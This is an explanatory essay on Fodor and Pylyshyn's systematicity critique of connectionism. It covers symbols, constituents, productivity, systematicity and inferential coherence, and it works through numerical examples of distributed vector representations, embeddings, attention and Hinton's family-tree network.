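# Symbols, vectors and Fodor and Pylyshyn's critique of connectionism

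## Symbols, vectors and what the two camps disagreed about

Fodor and Pylyshyn's critique of connectionism is an argument in the philosophy of cognitive science about the form that thoughts take inside a thinker. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn defended the older view that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. They opposed connectionism, which tries to explain cognition using networks of simple units joined by weighted connections. They argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and that a network explains this only if it implements a symbol system. Many defenders of networks answer that a concept is a vector, a list of numbers, and that what a thinker learns about Tuesday carries over to Thursday because the two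 vectors are close. Much of the disagreement depends on a few technical terms that both sides use.

### Symbols and rules that apply by form

In this debate, a symbol is a discrete item that stands for something and can occur unchanged as part of larger expressions. For example, "Mary" is the same name in "Mary sings" and in "John loves Mary". A constituent is a meaningful part of a complex representation. "Mary" is a constituent of "John loves Mary". "ohn lo" is also part of that sentence, but it isn't a constituent because it means nothing.

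Logic shows why constituents are useful. One of its rules allows us to infer P from any expression of the form "P and Q". From "Gail is tall and Alan is bald", we can infer "Gail is tall". From "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)", we can infer the whole first bracket. The rule depends only on the shape of the expression. To apply it, a device finds the "and" that joins the two main parts and copies the part on the left. It needs no information about Gail or tallness, and if the long expression is true, the short one is true as well. The symbolic view is attractive because it offers an account of how a physical mechanism, driven by the shapes of its symbols, could move from one thought to another in a way that makes sense. Fodor and Pylyshyn admit that English is less regular than logic. "The flag is red, white and blue" does not imply "the flag is blue". They conclude that either English is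 not the language in which people think, or the link between form and meaning is subtler in English than in logic.

The language of thought hypothesis, which Fodor put forward in 1975, claims that thinking uses an inner system of representations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* lists two requirements for this system. First, some representations must be atomic and others compound, with every compound made of constituents that are themselves atomic or compound. Second, the meaning of a compound must depend only on the meanings of its constituents and their arrangement, a principle called compositionality. The hypothesis does not claim that people think in English or that they can observe these representations by introspection.

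A Classical architecture is a design in which mental representations have constituents and mental processes are sensitive to how these are arranged. Fodor and Pylyshyn mean this literally, as a claim about brains. Write F for the mapping from expressions to brain states, and R for some physical way of joining two states. Then for any P and Q,

F(P and Q) = R( F(P), F(Q) ).

For "(A and B) and C" the equation applies twice, and the physical relation that connects A to B is the same one that connects "A and B" to C. This physical structure must also cause the system's behaviour, so a machine that stored such expressions but whose behaviour had some other cause would not count as Classical.

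### Units, weights and vectors

A connectionist network consists of units and the connections between them, and contains no expressions. Each unit has a level of activity, which is a number, and each connection has a weight. A unit can excite another through a connection with a positive weight and inhibit it through one with a negative weight. An activity vector lists the activities of a group of units in a fixed order.

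Rogers and McClelland (2014), in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, describe what a unit does at each step. It multiplies every incoming activity by the weight on that connection, adds up the products, adds a constant of its own (the bias), and passes the total through a function that sets its new activity:

activity of unit i = f( w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b ).

The sum of products is a dot product. Suppose three units have activities (1, 0, 1) and their connections to a fourth unit have weights (2, −3, 0.5). The dot product is 2 + 0 + 0.5 = 2.5. A fifth unit, with incoming weights (−1, 4, 0.5), gets −0.5 from the same three. If the biases are zero and f keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero, this layer turns the vector (1, 0, 1) into (2.5, 0). Larger layers do the same with a bigger table of weights, one row for each receiving unit, and a deep network feeds the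 output of each layer into the next. Learning means changing the weights, usually in small steps that reduce the error in the output.

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate the contrast with two toy machines. The Classical machine writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. In the connectionist machine, activity in a node labelled "A and B" excites a connected node labelled "A". Both machines get from "A and B" to "A". But the Classical machine's expression "A and B" contains "A" as a part, and one rule covers every conjunction. In the connectionist machine only the label has parts, and erasing the labels wouldn't change how the network runs. The network also needs a further connection to get from "C and D" to "C".

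This network, with a single node for a whole proposition, is a caricature, as Fodor and Pylyshyn more or less say. They add that nothing relevant changes if each node is really a pattern over a cluster of units, a claim their opponents later disputed.

### One unit per concept, or a pattern over many

The simplest way to represent concepts in a network is to give each one its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart call this a local representation in their 1986 chapter *Distributed Representations*. In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many concepts. The table shows four concepts represented both ways, with invented values.

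| Concept | Local code | Animal | Hairy | Heavier than a person | Fits in one hand | Edible | Has a handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gorilla | 0 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Onion | 0 0 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cup | 0 0 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the local code the dot product of any two different concepts is zero, so a chimpanzee is no more like a gorilla than like a cup. In the distributed code chimpanzee and gorilla score 2, onion and cup score 1, and chimpanzee and onion score 0. If the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes weights on units that gorillas share, so its predictions about gorillas change too. Distributed codes also need fewer units, since six on-off units can form 64 patterns but can represent only six concepts with one unit per concept. But two patterns laid over the same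 units blend, so to represent chimpanzees liking onions, Hinton and colleagues used separate groups of units for the one who likes and the thing liked.

Each column on the right of the table is a microfeature, a fine-grained property represented by one unit or, in later work, by one direction in a vector space. Real microfeatures are seldom this easy to interpret. A network usually learns them from the statistics of its training examples, and they may not match any English word.

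Fodor and Pylyshyn deny that microfeatures are constituents of a concept, and so deny that they give networks constituent structure. "Has a handle" may belong to the definition of a cup, but it is not part of the symbol CUP in the way that "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary". Similarly, "is an unmarried man" defines "is a bachelor" but is not part of that phrase. Spreading a representation over a thousand neurons does not give it meaningful parts either. On this narrow point they seem to be right, because a list of features is not a sentence, but that does not rule out a vector carrying sentence structure in some less obvious way.

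Later networks learn their distributed codes for words, which are called embeddings. An embedding is a vector that a network assigns to a word and adjusts during training, typically while learning to predict missing words, so that words with similar uses end up with similar vectors. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) traces the method to a toy demonstration by David Rumelhart and colleagues and then to work by Bengio's group on real sentences. Bengio and his coauthors write that a symbol in logic has no meaningful internal structure and gets its meaning from its relations to other symbols, whereas an activity vector has a rich internal structure of similarities.

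A word's embedding is the same wherever the word occurs, and attention lets the other words in a sentence alter it. The network computes three more vectors from the vector at each position, a query, a key and a value, each using its own table of learned weights. To update the word "it" in "the cup fell because it was wet", the network takes the dot product of the query for "it" with the key of every word in reach, and turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1. It then averages the value vectors, weighted by those shares. If "cup" gets a share of 0.8, the result for "it" consists mostly of the value vector for "cup". The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, stacks many layers of this operation, with several sets of queries, keys and values in each. The shares depend on the sentence, so how much each vector contributes can change from one sentence to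 the next, whereas most networks of the 1980s had only fixed connections between their units.

### The revival of 1986

From the late 1950s through the 1970s, most cognitive psychologists took the mind to be a discrete symbol processor, something like a serial computer. Rogers and McClelland illustrate this approach with a small program that forms the English past tense by fetching the sounds of a verb, adding the regular ending and adjusting the ending to fit. The program handles most verbs, as well as invented ones, but forms like "went" need a separate list of exceptions. The line between rule and exception is also blurred, since "said" and "kept" are irregular but still carry the regular ending. Grammatical rules had a similar problem. In both "the birdwatcher saw the bird with binoculars" and "the bird saw the birdwatcher with binoculars", readers take the birdwatcher to have the binoculars.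 They work out the structure of each sentence from what they know about birds, and rules based only on form can't use that knowledge.

Networks had already been an alternative in the late 1950s and early 1960s, when Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple network that learned. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights would need an impractically large number of parts to compute some simple functions, such as whether the number of lit points is odd or even. Interest in networks then faded. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, replied that the theorems hold only for one layer, and that procedures now existed for training networks with several layers. The best known is backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to find how each weight should change.

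That two-volume work, by a group that began meeting in San Diego in January 1982, brought networks back into psychology. Its editors offered their models as alternatives to the ones that had dominated the field, but it is less clear how deep the rivalry went. The opening chapter, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton's *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, compares the new models to subatomic physics, which describes the inside of the atom without denying that atoms interact. Hinton and colleagues go further in the same volume. They write that distributed representations are better seen as a way of implementing schemes such as production systems (sets of if-then rules) than as an alternative to them. They add that implementing the schemes this way brings useful properties, such as automatic generalisation. Some leading connectionists had therefore partly accepted the description of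 their models as implementations two years before the critique.

### Levels of description

How much one concedes by using the word "implementation" depends on a distinction that both camps took seriously. The vision scientist David Marr had argued in 1982 that any information-processing machine needs to be described at three levels: what it computes and why, the representations and procedure it uses, and the hardware it runs on. Two programs that sort a list alphabetically can be identical at the first level but quite different at the second, so one may become much slower than the other as the list grows. Implementation is the lower-level machinery that carries out a process whose explanatory description is at a higher level.

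The psychologist Donald Broadbent used Marr's levels to argue that distributed memory models describe hardware and are therefore irrelevant to psychology. Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, answered that he had left out the middle level. Their models specify representations and procedures, and they predict speed and error, which psychological experiments measure. Rumelhart and McClelland also rejected the idea that a symbolic theory relates to the brain as a high-level program relates to its compiled machine code, because no compiler guarantees that the theory and the brain match exactly. They preferred the comparison with Newtonian mechanics and quantum theory, in which the higher-level account is a useful approximation that fails in some conditions.

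Fodor and Pylyshyn count any level at which a system's states represent the world as a cognitive level. A theory of cognitive architecture, in their view, describes the operations on those states. Showing that neurons form a network therefore doesn't show that the mind has a connectionist architecture, because the same neurons might be running a Classical system.

### What was not in dispute

Both sides believe in mental representations. Some connectionists spoke of "subsymbolic" processes. On Fodor and Pylyshyn's reading, subsymbolic states still have meanings, only finer-grained ones, though the term can suggest that there are no representations.

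No one denies that networks are powerful enough, either. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out in 1986 that simple threshold units can make up any computing machine, including a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Their one reservation was that a real brain is finite, whereas a Turing machine has unlimited tape. Fodor and Pylyshyn quote the passage with approval, because a network built that way would implement the architecture they favour. So showing that a network can handle sentences does not by itself refute them.

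A Classical machine must have structured expressions for its operations to work on. It may follow rules stored in its memory, or its way of operating may be built in, and it may perform many operations at once. So neither explicit rules nor parallel processing separates the two camps.

The two camps disagree about how representations are related. In the connectionist picture that Fodor and Pylyshyn attack, representations are related only causally, through nodes exciting or inhibiting one another. In the Classical picture, one representation can also be part of another, and processes respond to that structure. Vectors complicate the choice because they have an internal structure that the simple nodes of the 1988 critique lacked, can be more or less similar to one another, and can be combined arithmetically in ways that strings of symbols cannot. This raises the question of whether representing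 concepts as continuous vectors avoids the critique.

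## The classical case: thought is systematic, so it has constituents

Fodor and Pylyshyn argue from facts about what people and animals can think to a conclusion about the structure of their mental representations. They offer four arguments, which they regard as versions of much the same argument, and admit that very little in them is new. They think this reasoning had already defeated the psychologists Donald Hebb, Charles Osgood and Clark Hull, who had explained behaviour by association decades earlier, and that nothing important had changed since.

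### Two claims and two machines

A Classical architecture is one in which mental representations have a combinatorial syntax and semantics, as the language of thought hypothesis requires, and mental processes are sensitive to that structure.

A theory could accept the first claim without the second. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that ideas are like pictures, and the parts of a picture of a horse are generally pictures of parts of a horse. But the main mental process in his theory was association, which only changes how likely one idea is to follow another and makes no use of an idea's parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn remark that someone in this position has "the can but not the opener". They add that Hume cheated by also allowing himself a faculty of imagination, which could combine the ideas of a horse and a horn into the idea of a unicorn.

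The two toy machines that get from "A and B" to "A" differ on both claims. The Classical machine detaches part of the expression, so the form that makes the inference valid also causes the machine to draw it. The connectionist machine relies on a link between two nodes. If it learned that link, it usually did so because the nodes were often active together during training. The four arguments are meant to show that minds resemble the Classical machine.

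### Productivity

The oldest of the arguments concerns the number of thoughts a person can have. It is most closely associated with the linguist Noam Chomsky, and it runs as follows:

1. Under idealisation, a person can think unboundedly many different thoughts.
2. A person is finite, and so cannot have a separate atomic representation for each of them.
3. A finite system can represent unboundedly many things only by building compound representations out of parts, with the content of each compound depending on its parts.
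4. So mental representations have constituents.

As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a traffic light has three signals and can never produce a fourth, because it cannot combine them. But a logical notation with just two letters and the word "and" can produce ever longer expressions.

The first premise is the controversial one, because nobody uses more than a finite number of sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this to limits on memory, attention and time, and compare it to arithmetic. Someone who knows how to add knows enough to add any two numbers, even though some sums would take longer than a lifetime. They also point out that people often understand and produce language better when given more time, more motivation, or a pencil and paper, which is easy to explain if those people already had the knowledge and were only short of resources. There is also a methodological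 reason to treat the ability as unbounded, which is that it stops a theorist from "explaining" the ability by storing every answer in a table.

If the premise is true, it favours machines that keep memory and program separate. Adding tape to a Turing machine leaves its program unchanged. In a network, adding memory means adding units, which changes the connections and therefore the machine. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that a connectionist architecture cannot have expandable memory and so cannot be productive.

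Rumelhart and McClelland had already rejected the first premise in 1986. They denied that such capacities are "of the essence of human computation", and gave this sentence as evidence: "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved." It is grammatical, and it means that the girl hit the boy, the boy kissed the man, and the man moved. But most readers get lost because the clauses are nested in the middle of one another, which is called centre-embedding. A parser with recursive rules, which can apply to their own output, can parse the sentence easily. Rumelhart and McClelland took this to count against recursive parsers as models of people. They wanted to explain human sentence processing by mechanisms that networks can readily implement.

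Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that this difficulty is compatible with their theory. On their theory, performance depends on both what a person knows and the resources available, and there were already Classical accounts, with some experimental support, of why centre-embedding is so demanding. People can follow other recursive sentences, such as "This is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which a speaker can keep extending without confusing anyone, so recursion itself isn't the problem. Rumelhart and McClelland's example shows at most that people can't parse some recursive structures, but to refute productivity they would have to show that people can't parse any.

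McClelland and his colleague Alan Kawamoto also suggested that, in the easy sentences, listeners may only need to connect each phrase to its neighbours, without ever recovering the recursive structure as a whole. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that some easy sentences depend on connections between distant words. In "Which book did the girl who lives next door promise her brother she would read?", listeners easily connect "which book" with "read".

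This answer removes an objection to productivity, but it does not establish that thought is productive. A mind that could handle several levels of embedding and then broke down would produce much the same evidence as an unbounded mind with a poor memory. Fodor and Pylyshyn concede that no a priori argument can settle whether to idealise, and that the test is whether the idealisation leads to successful science. Others continued to doubt the idealisation, including Christiansen (1992) in *The (Non)Necessity of Recursion in Natural Language Processing*. As Fodor and Pylyshyn read them, Rumelhart and McClelland agreed that if recursion were essential to human thought, networks would have to provide it by implementing a Classical system. Fodor and Pylyshyn then set the productivity argument aside and look for one whose premises a connectionist would accept.

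### Systematicity

Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Any native speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call linguistic abilities systematic, meaning that the ability to use some sentences comes with the ability to use others.

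Learning vocabulary, on the other hand, really is like learning a phrase book. Someone may know the word "cat" and have never heard of a "deciduous conifer". Systematicity therefore comes from grammar. Suppose English allows sentences of the form noun phrase, transitive verb, noun phrase, and a speaker knows the noun phrases "John" and "the girl" and the verb "loves". The pattern yields four sentences:

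- John loves John.
- John loves the girl.
- The girl loves John.
- The girl loves the girl.

A speaker who has mastered the pattern gets all four together. With 100 noun phrases and 50 verbs, the pattern yields 100 × 50 × 100 = 500,000 sentences. If sentences had no parts, understanding one would not bring an understanding of another, just as knowing the word "rabbit" does not bring knowledge of the word "tree". Fodor and Pylyshyn also cite evidence from Steven Pinker that children never go through a stage in which noun phrases have one internal structure as subjects and another as objects.

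They then make the same argument about thought:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and the same holds for thoughts quite generally.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind must explain it.
3. Thinking a thought involves being in a representational state.
4. The best explanation is that the two representations have the same parts in different arrangements.
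5. So mental representations have constituents.

Connectionists accept the third premise. For people, the first follows from the facts about language if understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses. The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that there don't seem to be any other explanations, so finding one could undermine the argument.

A complex thought could be represented by an inner state that has no parts. A single node can stand for a complicated state of affairs, just as a single flag can mean that a ship has fever on board and wants a doctor. So both camps can agree that the thought that P and Q has the thought that P as a part, and still disagree about whether the inner state that represents it has parts.

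Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the first premise to animals without language. An animal that could represent that a stands in some relation R to b (aRb), but not that b stands in R to a (bRa), would be "aRb sighted but bRa blind". A trainer could teach it to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but never the one in which the triangle is larger than the square. Fodor and Pylyshyn are "prepared to bet" that animals are not generally like this. They allow for exceptions, since an animal may well respond to some whole patterns, such as a predator's shape or its own species' song, through a representation that has no parts. But they report no experiments on the general claim, so for animals the first premise is only a reasonable guess.

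A mind with no systematicity would be a punctate mind, whose abilities are unrelated to one another. Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine one that can think exactly seventy-four unrelated thoughts. They hold that such minds never occur and that a theory that allows for them is badly wrong.

Systematicity assumes much less than productivity, because it concerns what people can actually do, not what they could do with unlimited memory. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, describes an insect-like creature with only four thoughts: that warm food is near, that cold food is near, that warm water is near, and that cold water is near. Its thoughts are systematic because they include every combination of the two temperatures and two substances, but they are not productive because there are only four. So a connectionist can believe that human thought is finite in principle and still accept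 that it is systematic. Productivity does not guarantee systematicity either, because one can imagine a mind that has unboundedly many thoughts with some odd gaps among them.

### Compositionality

When being able to think one thought goes with being able to think another, the two thoughts are also related in meaning. Someone who understands "John loves the girl" will understand "the girl loves John", but may know nothing about quarks. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that shared parts do not fully explain this, because a part might change its meaning from one sentence to the next. For example, knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" usually mean is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket" when it means that he died. So the explanation also requires that a word make approximately the same contribution to the meaning of every expression in which it occurs.

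Entailments provide a second reason for the assumption. Something is a brown cow if and only if it is brown and it is a cow. The same holds for red squares and child prodigies, so the explanation should be general. Fodor and Pylyshyn's has three parts:

1. "Brown" is a constituent of "brown cow".
2. An adjective followed by a noun often works like two descriptions joined by "and".
3. "Brown" means the same thing in "is a brown cow" as in "is brown".

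The third part is easy to overlook. If "brown" meant brown before a noun but dead after "is", the inference would fail, because a brown cow need not be dead.

The argument moves from language to thought as before. People use sentences to express thoughts, so if being able to use one sentence brings the ability to use others with related meanings, being able to think one thought must bring the ability to think others with related contents. The explanation is that the representations of related thoughts share constituents, which keep their meanings from one thought to another. The argument also applies to animals. An animal that can learn that the triangle is above the square can presumably learn that the square is above the triangle, but it would be very surprising if this also made it able to learn that Washington was the first President of the United States.

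None of this requires English to be perfectly compositional. Fodor and Pylyshyn say it is uncertain how compositional natural languages are, though they suspect that people exaggerate the exceptions. For example, they argue that "chicken" has two meanings, an animal in "feed the chicken" and a food in "chicken to eat", and that the context selects one of them. If the surrounding words determined the meaning instead, so that "feed the" could turn a food into an animal, "feed the veal" ought to make sense too.

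"Good" needs a different treatment, since a good book is good to read and a good rest leaves one refreshed. Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that "good" always means something like "answering to the relevant interest", and that the noun determines which interest that is. Someone who has never heard of a flurg still knows that a good flurg answers to whatever interest people have in flurgs. These replies are plausible for the cases they cover, but they also show how open to dispute the phrase "approximately the same" is.

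### Inference

The fourth argument turns from which thoughts people can have to which conclusions they can draw. From "John and Mary went to the store", anyone can infer that John went to the store. The same goes for "John and Mary and Susan went to the store", and for a version with Sally added. Fodor and Pylyshyn claim that no one can draw the first and third of these inferences but not the second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this property inferential coherence. As an argument, it goes:

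1. People who can draw one inference of a given logical type can generally draw others of that type.
2. This is to be expected if the premises of all these inferences are represented in the same syntactic form and a single operation applies to that form.
3. If each premise is an atomic node, every inference needs its own connection, and having one connection does not imply having another.
4. So mental representations have constituents, and mental processes are sensitive to them.

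This argument's conclusion includes both claims that define a Classical architecture, whereas the other arguments mainly support the claim about representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn make an exception for inferences that differ greatly in length, since it would not be surprising if a mind could manage a short inference but not a very long one of the same type.

Nothing about nodes and connections makes a mind with arbitrary gaps in its inferences less likely than ours. A network could be wired to infer P from both "P and Q and R" and "P and Q", but it could just as easily be wired to infer P from the first and not the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn suggest stranger possibilities, such as a mind that simplifies only premises it acquired on a Tuesday, or only premises with an odd number of conjuncts.

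### A list or a generated set

Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can be systematic. An engineer could always add a node for bRa when adding one for aRb, and the resulting network would have no gaps of that kind. But they object that nothing in the architecture requires the engineer to do this.

They explain this as the difference between a list and a generated set. The four sentences about John and the girl form a generated set because two noun phrases, one verb and one rule produce them all. To get rid of "the girl loves John", one would have to remove a word or the rule, which would eliminate other sentences too, or add a special exception. If the four sentences were written in a list, one could cross out any of them without affecting the others.

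In Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, a network's representations form a list. On connectionist principles, they write, "any collection of (causally connected) representational states is a possible mind". Minds with gaps should therefore be common, and a mind without gaps would need a special explanation. A Classical theory would instead need a special explanation for a gap, such as a person who could think that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John.

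A connectionist could stipulate that all networks in actual brains happen to be systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this only restates the fact. They say the connectionist must still explain "how nature contrives to produce only systematic minds", which means describing a mechanism that ensures every network with a node for aRb also has one for bRa. The only mechanism they know of that produces systematicity throughout a mind is a Classical architecture.

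Fodor and Pylyshyn want a reason why connectionist networks should be systematic in general. A single network that passed every test of systematicity would not meet this standard, because they already accept that systematic networks are possible. Critics have since asked whether the Classical theory meets the same standard.

### The dilemma

*Systematicity redux*, a later paper, presents the challenge as a dilemma. Connectionism must explain the systematicity of thought to be an adequate theory of cognitive architecture, but if it does so by implementing a language of thought, it is not an alternative to one. The paper adds that, since thought is systematic, connectionism needs to explain systematicity without such an implementation.

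Fodor and Pylyshyn end with four options for connectionists. They can insist that mental representations have no structure, which leaves systematicity unexplained. They can accept structured representations but keep association as the only mental process, which was Hume's position and leaves it unclear why one thought should follow sensibly from another. They can present their networks as an account of how the brain implements a Classical system. Or they can give up trying to explain cognition in general and explain only the parts that consist of statistical inference. Fodor and Pylyshyn have no objection in principle to networks as implementations, but they think connectionism would lose many of its supporters if it took that option, because those supporters had hoped to do without symbols altogether.

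The fourth option was already being debated in 1988. Rumelhart and McClelland had built a network that learned to form English past tenses from correlations between the sounds of verbs and their past forms. Pinker and Alan Prince objected that such correlations fit neither how children learn the past tense nor what adults know about it. Fodor and Pylyshyn side with Pinker and Prince, and doubt that much of cognition consists of analysing statistical relations.

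Several researchers soon built networks intended to meet the challenge. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists models from 1988 onwards and comments that it was generally unclear whether they succeeded. The dilemma itself is part of the difficulty, because the better a network handles structure, the easier it is to say that it has implemented a Classical system. The dilemma is still fair, since a network might explain systematicity using representations that have no constituents. But good performance cannot decide the matter unless people also know how the network achieves it.

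### Where the argument can be attacked

In a 2004 paper cited by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Johnson argues that language is not systematic and that thought probably isn't either. Other critics accept that thought is systematic but deny that psychology has to explain why. They hold that it is part of what we mean by "thought" that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Lormand replies that we can still ask why people have so many thoughts and never have "pseudothoughts," which are just like thoughts except that the person who has one can't also think the related thoughts.

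Another possible explanation, from outside cognitive architecture, is that evolution has favoured creatures whose thoughts come in related groups. Lormand finds this believable for his four-thought insect, which might have all its representations from birth. It is much harder to believe for people, who have vast numbers of thoughts that vary from person to person and are presumably not all innate. Evolution might still explain why people have an architecture that produces systematicity, but we would still need to work out which architecture that is.

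Thought might be systematic without having sentence-like constituents. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson offer maps as an alternative. If a map can represent Boston as north of New York, rearranging it can represent New York as north of Boston, and there is no limit to the number of situations that maps can represent. Yet maps have no smallest meaningful units corresponding to words. There are many ways to cut a map into jigsaw pieces, and no one way is the right one. Maps may not replace a language of thought entirely, because it is less clear how they could represent abstract thoughts, but they do cast doubt on the inference from systematicity to sentence-like parts.

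The assumption that constituents keep their meanings is also open to dispute. The connectionist Paul Smolensky argued in 1988 that a symbol's content varies with context, and that its meanings have only a family resemblance to one another.

The remaining weak points concern the description of networks. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, object that the whole defence of the Classical view depends on the assumption that connectionism does without structured representations. They point to connectionists' many attempts to represent structure in networks, and conclude that structured representation cannot be the main point of disagreement.

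Fodor and Pylyshyn extend their argument from single nodes to distributed representations in one sentence of a footnote, and Lormand finds a gap in this step. If each thought has its own node, or its own separate group of units, a network may have the units for one thought and lack those for another. But in many networks, different thoughts are different patterns of activity over the same units, so a network that has the units for one thought also has the units for the other. This doesn't explain why a network that can produce one pattern can also produce the other, but Lormand argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn give no reason to think that this problem has no general solution. He still expects that the networks that solve it will have a language of thought.

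## The similarity case: Tuesday and Thursday as neighbouring vectors

When a network represents different things as patterns over the same units, some patterns are closer together than others. Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton base the best-known recent argument for vectors on this fact in *Deep Learning for AI*, their published Turing Award lecture. If the vectors for Tuesday and Thursday are very similar, they write, "they will have very similar causal effects on other vectors of neural activity". A network that learns something about Tuesday therefore learns much the same thing about Thursday. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton call this automatic generalisation and regard it as the main advantage of representing concepts as vectors.

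Suppose a symbolic program stores the fact that the library closes early on Tuesday. Its symbols for Tuesday and Thursday have no inner structure that makes them alike, so it can't infer anything about Thursday from this fact unless someone adds a rule about weekdays or a statement that the two days are similar in the relevant way.

Bengio, LeCun and Hinton argue against what they call the logic-inspired paradigm in AI, in which researchers design both the symbolic expressions and the rules of inference by hand. Their article does not cite Fodor and Pylyshyn, but its argument is relevant to the 1988 critique because both are about the form that a concept takes inside a thinker.

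### Why close vectors have similar effects

Suppose a network represents each day by the activities of three units, with Tuesday = (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) and Thursday = (0.9, 0.4, 0.3). Another unit receives these activities through weights of 1, 1 and 0.5. Leaving out the bias, its totals are:

- Tuesday: 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.05 = 1.35
- Thursday: 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.15 = 1.45

The totals are close, and this is not a lucky choice of numbers. For any weights w and any two input vectors x and y,

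|w·x − w·y| = |w·(x − y)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖x − y‖.

The double bars mean the length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. So the outputs can differ by at most the length of the weight vector times the distance between the inputs. Here the weights have length √(1 + 1 + 0.25) = 1.5 and the two days are 0.2 apart, so the limit is 0.3. The actual difference is 0.1, because the days differ only in their third number, which has the smallest weight. A unit with weights (0, 0, 1.5) would reach the limit, with outputs of 0.15 and 0.45. Replacing negative totals with zero cannot increase the difference, so a similar limit holds for a whole network, although each further layer of weights may increase it.

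To learn an exception, such as the library closing early on Tuesday but not on Thursday, a unit might have to output 1 for Tuesday and 0 for Thursday. By the same inequality, its weight vector would then need a length of at least 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. Networks usually start with small weights and change them gradually, so they tend to produce similar outputs for the two days until they have trained enough on examples that distinguish them.

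Learning about one input carries over to similar inputs for a related reason. A simple learning rule changes each weight in proportion to the activity that arrives through it. If the output for Tuesday is too low, the rule might add half the Tuesday vector to the weights. The output for any other input then rises by half of that input's dot product with Tuesday. The table compares this with learning in a network that has a separate unit for each concept. It uses (0, 0.1, 0.9) as the shared-unit vector for "onion".

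| Input | Rise in output, shared units | Rise in output, separate units |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Thursday | 0.50 | 0 |
| Onion | 0.065 | 0 |

When the two days share units, training on Tuesday helps Thursday slightly more than Tuesday itself, because Thursday's vector is a little longer. The training has no effect on Thursday if the days have separate units.

A network with a separate unit for each concept can still generalise if its designer adds a process for it. Hinton and colleagues describe networks in which activating one concept's unit partly activates the units for similar concepts, so the information stored about those concepts also has some effect. They admit that these networks are hard to distinguish cleanly from distributed ones, since in both a single concept activates many units. But with distributed patterns, generalisation follows from the representation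 itself, so the designer doesn't have to add a process.

### Apes and onions

The idea is much older than the weekday example. In their 1986 chapter, Hinton and colleagues made the same point with chimpanzees, gorillas and onions, and also explained how a network could correct a generalisation that went too far. Suppose the patterns for all apes share one part, and the rest of each pattern distinguishes the species. When the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes the weights from both parts, because there is not yet any evidence of whether this is true of apes in general or only of chimpanzees.

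If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections cancel the changes to the shared part, and liking onions remains specific to chimpanzees. If gibbons and orangutans like onions too, the changes to the shared part reinforce each other, and the network learns that apes like onions. The shared part represents a type, and the whole pattern represents an instance of it. An animal can belong to several types at once, because one subset of its microfeatures may be common to all apes and another to all pets.

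But the same spreading of changes is harmful when the task is to remember a set of unrelated facts, and researchers then call it interference. Choosing patterns whose dot products are all zero avoids interference but also removes the generalisation.

### The family-tree network

In many early demonstrations, the experimenter chose the patterns, so it was no surprise that similar things had similar vectors. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) showed that a network could learn suitable patterns itself.

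The task used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The trees had the same shape, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. Twelve relationships, such as father, wife and niece, gave 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunt Jennifer". The network received the first person and the relationship, and had to activate the unit for every correct answer, which for Colin and "aunt" meant two units.

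Each of the 24 people and 12 relationships had a separate input unit, so the inputs did not indicate that any two people were alike. The 24 person units fed into a group of six units, and the relationship units fed into another six. Both groups fed into a layer of twelve units, which led through a layer of six to the 24 output units. With only six units to represent 24 people, the network had to use distributed patterns.

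Hinton trained it on 100 of the facts, adjusting the weights by backpropagation after each of 1,500 passes through them. He then examined the six units that encoded the first person. One mainly distinguished English people from Italian people. Another encoded the person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle one, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The input did not explicitly encode any of these features. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams describe the same network in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986) and point out that most of the six units ignored nationality, so each English person had a vector very similar to that of their Italian counterpart.

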